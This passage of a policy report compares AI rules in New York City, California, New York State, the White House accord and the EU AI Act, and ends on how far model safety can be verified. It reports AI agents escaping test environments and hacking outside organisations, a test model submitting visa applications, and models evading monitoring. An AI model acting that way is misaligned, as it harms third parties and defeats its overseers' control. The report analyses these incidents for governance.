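Suppose that 600 men and 400 women apply for a job at a bank, and the tool selects 240 of the men and 120 of the women for an interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Since 1978, federal guidelines have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the bank has still met its audit duty, though the published ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues under discrimination law.

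Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Some disparities appear only in the combinations. For example, a tool might select 40 of 100 white men, 20 of 100 white women, 20 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women would then have the same overall selection rate, as would white and Black applicants, but white women and Black men would each have an impact ratio of 0.5.

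A published audit can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if an employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The rules also don't require a test of whether a gap could be due to chance. With 60 men and 40 women instead of 600 and 400, the tool in the first example would have the same ratio of 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in ten even if the tool treated both groups equally. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose at random would usually have a ratio close to 1.

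Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the law and built software to produce such audits. They list data requirements, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself among the areas that need attention. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool quite differently.

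### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Few employers publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for them from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

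However, a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the rules do not cover its tool. They apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. A bank whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal considerations, for example, needs no audit. As in South Korea and Britain, human review can take a system out of the rules, and the company itself first decides whether it does.

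This discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all of the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results have a reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover them. Suppose that 50 of 100 employers use tools that score below 0.8. If 15 employers with good results publish them and only one with a bad result does, about 94% of the published audits will report ratios above 0.8.

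New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for finding employers who don't make the required disclosures. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's information line, operators directed only three correctly.

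The department had particular trouble spotting breaches by employers who disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). That is a serious flaw in a system that depends on complaints, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know is being used. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

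The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither step addresses the employer's discretion to decide whether Local Law 144 applies.

Amendments that took effect in Illinois in January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Giving notice therefore doesn't make a discriminatory use lawful.

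### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addresses much rarer and larger harms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It also has "no rigid testing regime", according to Fisher Phillips.

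The law applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. South Korea's threshold is roughly the same. Most duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A start-up with no revenue is therefore not large, even if it spends $2 billion on training and its model is dangerous.

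SB 53 focuses on *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed kind of model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Wrongly denying credit to a million people through automated scoring would not qualify.

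Each large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

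A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. They must send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but must describe the kind of information removed.

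Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with the power to act, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections could matter more than any of the published documents, because an employee may know that the company has skipped a test it promised to run. An engineer whose job doesn't involve safety incidents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

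Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers.

Nearly all these duties let the company set its own safety standard. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and another promises only to consider doing so. If both release a model without an outside test, the first has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the second has probably complied. This gives the first developer a reason to promise less in future.

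The incentive has limits. A framework must address every listed subject, and a company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. A visibly empty plan could also drive away customers and staff. But if an attorney general thinks a company's threshold for dangerous abilities is too high, there is no official threshold to compare it with.

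### New York State's RAISE Act

New York State has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

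The final text of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The original version identified large developers by their spending on computation, but the amended version uses revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This change excludes well-funded start-ups with no sales, as California's law does.

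| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can add detailed duties | Mainly the legislature | The new office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
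| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law. A short deadline warns officials earlier but gives them less reliable information, since a company may need weeks to find out why a model behaved as it did.

The new office's power to write rules may matter more in the long run. If several incident reports revealed the same weakness, the office could issue more detailed requirements without waiting for the legislature. According to Davis Polk, it can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules instead of compliance with its own rules.

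Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The first year of SB 53

Large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published the frameworks SB 53 requires, and outsiders have started to check whether developers follow them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required additional safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously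 for long periods.

Without a published framework, the group would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's conduct with. But the dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. No enforcement action by California's Attorney General under SB 53 appears to be public.

The state keeps incident reports confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft or alteration of a model's parameters, or loss of control of the model, counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

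In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive their developers in the process, California law probably did not require a report. Most people would want a regulator to hear about such a break-in, but the developer is the first to judge whether it must report one.

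*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The state could make the law considerably more useful through its choices about what the annual summary contains and how closely officials read the filings.

### The White House accord

The hacking incidents also led to a federal response. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" here simply means AI.

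The accord has fewer than 400 words and four main points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promise "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and promise to prevent their AI from unintentionally hacking other systems. Internal teams and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are to oversee this, and the companies will meet regularly. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

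Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Microsoft, which is developing its own models, did not sign. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, the UK, China and France did not join them.

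The government has since set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force then told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. This instruction covers far more than California's definition of an incident, but no comparable law backs it.

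The task force is planning a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A jailbreak tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. The White House said the force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

On 3 December the White House published the dates the six companies had agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the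 auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord requires a company to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check, and the company writes those standards itself. An auditor could still usefully check, for example, whether the controls work as the company claims. But the results will be no easier to compare between companies than China's chatbot scores. The accord also doesn't appear to require companies to publish the audits. The same companies have binding duties in the EU, where the AI Act regulates their most capable models directly.

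### Early access for the government

A separate federal scheme invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It comes from the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises. The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

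In early August the White House went through the details of its voluntary AI framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a 30-day testing window, access for trusted partners and a classified threshold. Secrecy may keep adversaries from learning which abilities worry the government, but it also means the public can't tell which models the government has examined or what it found.

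Early access is disclosure to the government instead of the public. It has a clear advantage over a published safety plan because officials can test the model with their own questions. Chinese officials do this too, but they can also refuse a filing, which U.S. officials cannot do.

The American scheme may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), argues that the resulting system works like licensing. If so, companies face the main burden of a licence but have no published criteria for getting one.

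### Evidence for later rules, or a substitute for them

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers don't yet know which rules would work. Brookings describes California's approach as structured transparency that builds an evidence base for future regulation without freezing a valuable technology. A test for dangerous abilities written into law today might be outdated within a year. Published frameworks let researchers compare methods, and incident reports show which safeguards fail. Disclosure also requires little extra work from companies, since most large developers already wrote such documents voluntarily. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and New York's amendments suggest he was right.

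In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the White House accord as a path to a self-regulatory standard. He considers it a positive step in many ways, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics reply that disclosure leaves companies to decide how safe their models must be. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government to set those standards and independent auditors to check every advanced model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles,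 such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

Local Law 144 counts against at least the simple form of the evidence-building argument. Two and a half years after enforcement began, the city still could not say how many employers were using hiring tools or how biased those tools were. Too many employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, and nobody collected the audits in one place. SB 53 should do better because it covers only a handful of large developers, who can't easily hide that they are training very large models, and it requires them to send reports to a state office. But its definition of an incident is so narrow that the office may learn little from the failures that occur.

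Disclosure also doesn't have to replace standards. New York State's new office could use what it learns to write them, and the RAISE Act would then work as supporters of disclosure describe. The danger is that companies and politicians will treat the published plans as sufficient. The public does not seem reassured so far. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September 2026, also reported in The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

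### Bills in Congress

Several senators want to go further than disclosure. A draft bill that negotiators from both parties discussed in September would give AI developers a *duty of care*, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking those steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The government could also block unsafe models, and the law would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

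A duty of reasonable care avoids the main weakness of SB 53, because a company couldn't lower its obligations by promising less. But "reasonable" is about as vague as "appropriate" in the accuracy requirement of the EU's AI Act. Officials or courts would have to decide what it means for each model, probably by comparing the company with its competitors.

The proposals differ most over who would evaluate the models:

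- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 under which the Department of Energy would run a testing programme that developers of the most advanced systems must join before release. In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).
- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI, like those for dangerous pathogens, with required safeguards for each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal supervisors do at large banks.
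- Anthropic circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

Examiners based permanently inside a company could observe its decisions as it makes them, which a programme that tests finished models would not allow. But the government would need to find examiners who understand frontier models and who have not recently left, and are not about to join, the companies they examine. Unlicensed evaluators would be easier to find, but a company could choose a lenient one.

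In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. SB 53 requires developers to hold a model back only if their own frameworks require it.

None of these proposals has become law. By late September the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and a Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill that Senator Mark Warner supported (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A narrower measure would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). This would bring federal law roughly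 in line with California's.

The hardest part of any deal is probably what happens to state laws. Companies would prefer one set of rules to separate reporting deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The groups that wrote to the Senate want federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. A federal override limited to catastrophic risks from frontier models would replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with something that might well be stricter. An override of all state and local AI laws could also remove Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring tools and New York City's audit requirement, which a federal duty to prevent catastrophes would not replace.

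## The EU's rules for the most capable models and their first enforcement

While the US Congress debates safety duties for AI developers, the EU already has some. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, it emerged that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission may soon open formal investigations, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

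### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act attaches duties to large language models themselves because they have no single use, whereas it classes a credit-scoring system as high-risk because of what banks use it for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for which models the rules cover. Training must have taken more than 10²³ FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the rules because it can only play chess.

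The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of these models. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities to request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

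A software firm that builds a loan tool on another company's language model, for example, is entitled to that information. If the firm trains the model further on loan records, it becomes the provider of the modified model only when that training uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than training on loan records requires.

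### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

*Article 51*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies plan their computing long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to report a model within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold.

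A provider can argue that its model is an exception, for example because it is much less capable than the most advanced models, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make a capable model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. Under South Korea's guidelines, by contrast, having a good human reviewer can take a system out of the high-impact category.

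artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the four additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks.

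The security duty was evidently written to stop thieves from breaking in and copying the model. The incidents of 2026 instead involved the model escaping. Containing a model fits more naturally under the duty to reduce risks, which expressly covers risks from a model's development.

### The code's safety chapter

Article 55 sets no threshold for unacceptable risk. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code that summer, while xAI signed only this chapter and Meta refused to sign.

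Each signatory writes a framework for managing each systemic risk. For each risk, it normally defines *risk tiers*, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The signatory also explains why it considers the risk acceptable below a given tier.

Suppose a company sets its critical tier for cyberattacks at completing half of 40 simulated break-ins without help. Its new model completes 12, or 30%. The true rate probably lies between about 18% and 45%, so the model seems to be below the tier. But the code also requires a safety margin, since the tests may have missed something and the model may improve after release. If better software tools typically raise the success rate by ten percentage points, the upper end of the range would be 55%, and the company would find it hard to call the margin adequate.

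Another company could set its tier at 80% or choose easier break-ins, and the code sets no official figure to prevent this. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. However, SB 53 mainly requires developers to keep their published promises, while in the EU the law itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission can therefore conclude that a company followed its framework and still broke the law because the framework was too lenient.

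If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. Both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. Outside testing is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The exception for failed searches is understandable because few people can do this work, but a company that offers poor terms or little time will find fewer evaluators.

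The company sends the AI Office its framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model with the test results and the reasons for releasing it. In some cases it may send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

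### Why signing gives no presumption of conformity

Companies that have signed the code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still find that evidence insufficient. Under Article 55, only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. As with the labelling code, companies that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply.

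This seems right, given how much the code leaves companies to decide. If signing shifted the burden of proof, a company could choose a lenient tier, stay below it, and leave the Commission to prove that the tier was wrong, even though the company holds nearly all the relevant evidence.

Signing the code has legal value because the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The commitments also give investigators something specific to check. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable, as Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

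### What the Commission can do

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces these rules. It usually begins by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through outside experts.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures the Commission can then request. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This request does not require an evaluation, even though it is harsher, and need only be "necessary and appropriate". If a provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

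As with the labelling rules, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Negligence is enough, so a developer can be fined even if it did not intend its agent to attack anybody. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

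Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), said that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market, which seems to conflict with Article 93. He argued more convincingly that a restriction might not matter if the model remains available on the internet. The think tank CEPS (2026) similarly observes, in discussing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that anyone can copy a downloadable model across a border.

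A recall would have achieved even less against an unreleased model that existed only on its developer's servers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests clarifying which safeguards the regulator could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. Cutting off access would address the summer's incidents much more directly than a recall.

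### From the first questions to the planned investigations

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July.

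By early September, another incident involving OpenAI's models, which affected a German website, had become public. Later that month, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an earlier escape in May, which Soares says the Act required it to do.

By September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first use of the new powers. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found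 them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a company may have run its usual checks and still missed what an agent was doing, and the same checks would be weaker evidence of safety in future.

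On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could open in December, but the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment. As of 6 December, the Commission has not announced an investigation, and opening one would not mean it had found a breach.

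### Whether the research exemption covers the tests

Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced in the AI law database ETO AGORA, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. On a plain reading, this exemption covers a company's tests of an unreleased model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, gives the same interpretation and adds that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in pre-market research.

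Most product law works similarly. A carmaker doesn't need sales approval for a prototype that it drives only on its own test track. The difficulty arises when the prototype causes harm outside the track. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

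Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer that meant to keep its agent inside a simulation was not running such a trial, even though Hugging Face's systems were real. The argument that this was real-world testing would be stronger if the developer had knowingly given the agent access to the internet.

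The Commission has a better argument about internal use. It told MLex that the companies' internal use of their models, including for testing, might count as placing them on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Its guidelines support this when a model is used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also covers models that a provider builds into its own AI system and puts into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk.

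The exemption might no longer apply if a company's engineers already relied on the model to write code for its products. The case against the exemption is much weaker if they had only tested the model. An American company could also reply that it used the model only in the United States and never placed it on the EU market.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act generally covers systems that a company uses internally. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, but Apollo Research doubts that work towards a commercial product qualifies. It accepts, however, that Article 2(8) exempts testing before any deployment, internal or external. Even a broad reading of the Act may therefore leave out the tests that went wrong.

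The Commission also told Soares that the duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Its guidelines treat everything the same provider develops from that run as one model. For example, a company might sell a chatbot and then train the same underlying model further for a new agent, which escapes during a test. In the Commission's view, the agent is a later stage of a model already on the market, so the exemption for testing before market placement would not apply.

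This is probably the Commission's strongest argument, but it depends on each model's history. MLex describes the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased, while The Next Web reported that one of them was the company's flagship, Sol. Under this argument, the developer of a model from an entirely new training run would have had duties during the test if it later released the model, but perhaps not if it scrapped it, even though the hack would have harmed the victim just as much. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

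Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that publishes the newsletter, argues that the law cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good reason to want a narrow exemption, but a court might leave it to legislators to close the gap. Other laws, including those on hacking and liability, may apply in the meantime.

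The Commission may be able to take some action without winning this argument. Both companies have other models on the EU market and must answer questions about those truthfully, whatever the exemption covers. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though the legal experts who objected in October would presumably dispute that too. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it relies on the exemption.

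### The open letter on self-declarations

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about, for example, training compute and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

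The description fits most of the steps in the code. The company estimates its own training compute, defines its risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It usually chooses the outside evaluators, too. The incident that OpenAI did not report in May shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on the company to report incidents.

The Commission considers the existing law sufficient. When journalists asked in September about a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the code's requirement for outside evaluation, and their chief executives have backed a slower pace. However, neither company appears to have answered the letter publicly.

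The two sides are partly talking about different things. The Commission can legally demand access to a model and test it to check what companies declare. The letter is about whether it has the people and equipment to do so. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, agrees that the powers exist but told Soares the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. CEPS likewise wants an office that can evaluate a model's hacking abilities itself.

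Training compute would be easier to check than test results, because it leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity use. To check the 12 break-ins out of 40 in the earlier example, the AI Office would need the model, the test environment, the same software tools, and staff who could tell whether the model was performing below its ability. It could then add break-in tasks that the company had never seen.

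## How far the safety of a very complex system can be verified

If the AI Office had all the staff it wanted and complete access to a company's model, it could test the model, try to prove mathematical statements about it, inspect its internal workings and written reasoning, and audit the company. Each method can establish something useful, but even together they can't yet show that a large model is safe in every situation in which it will be used.

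### Testing

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. If a model fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

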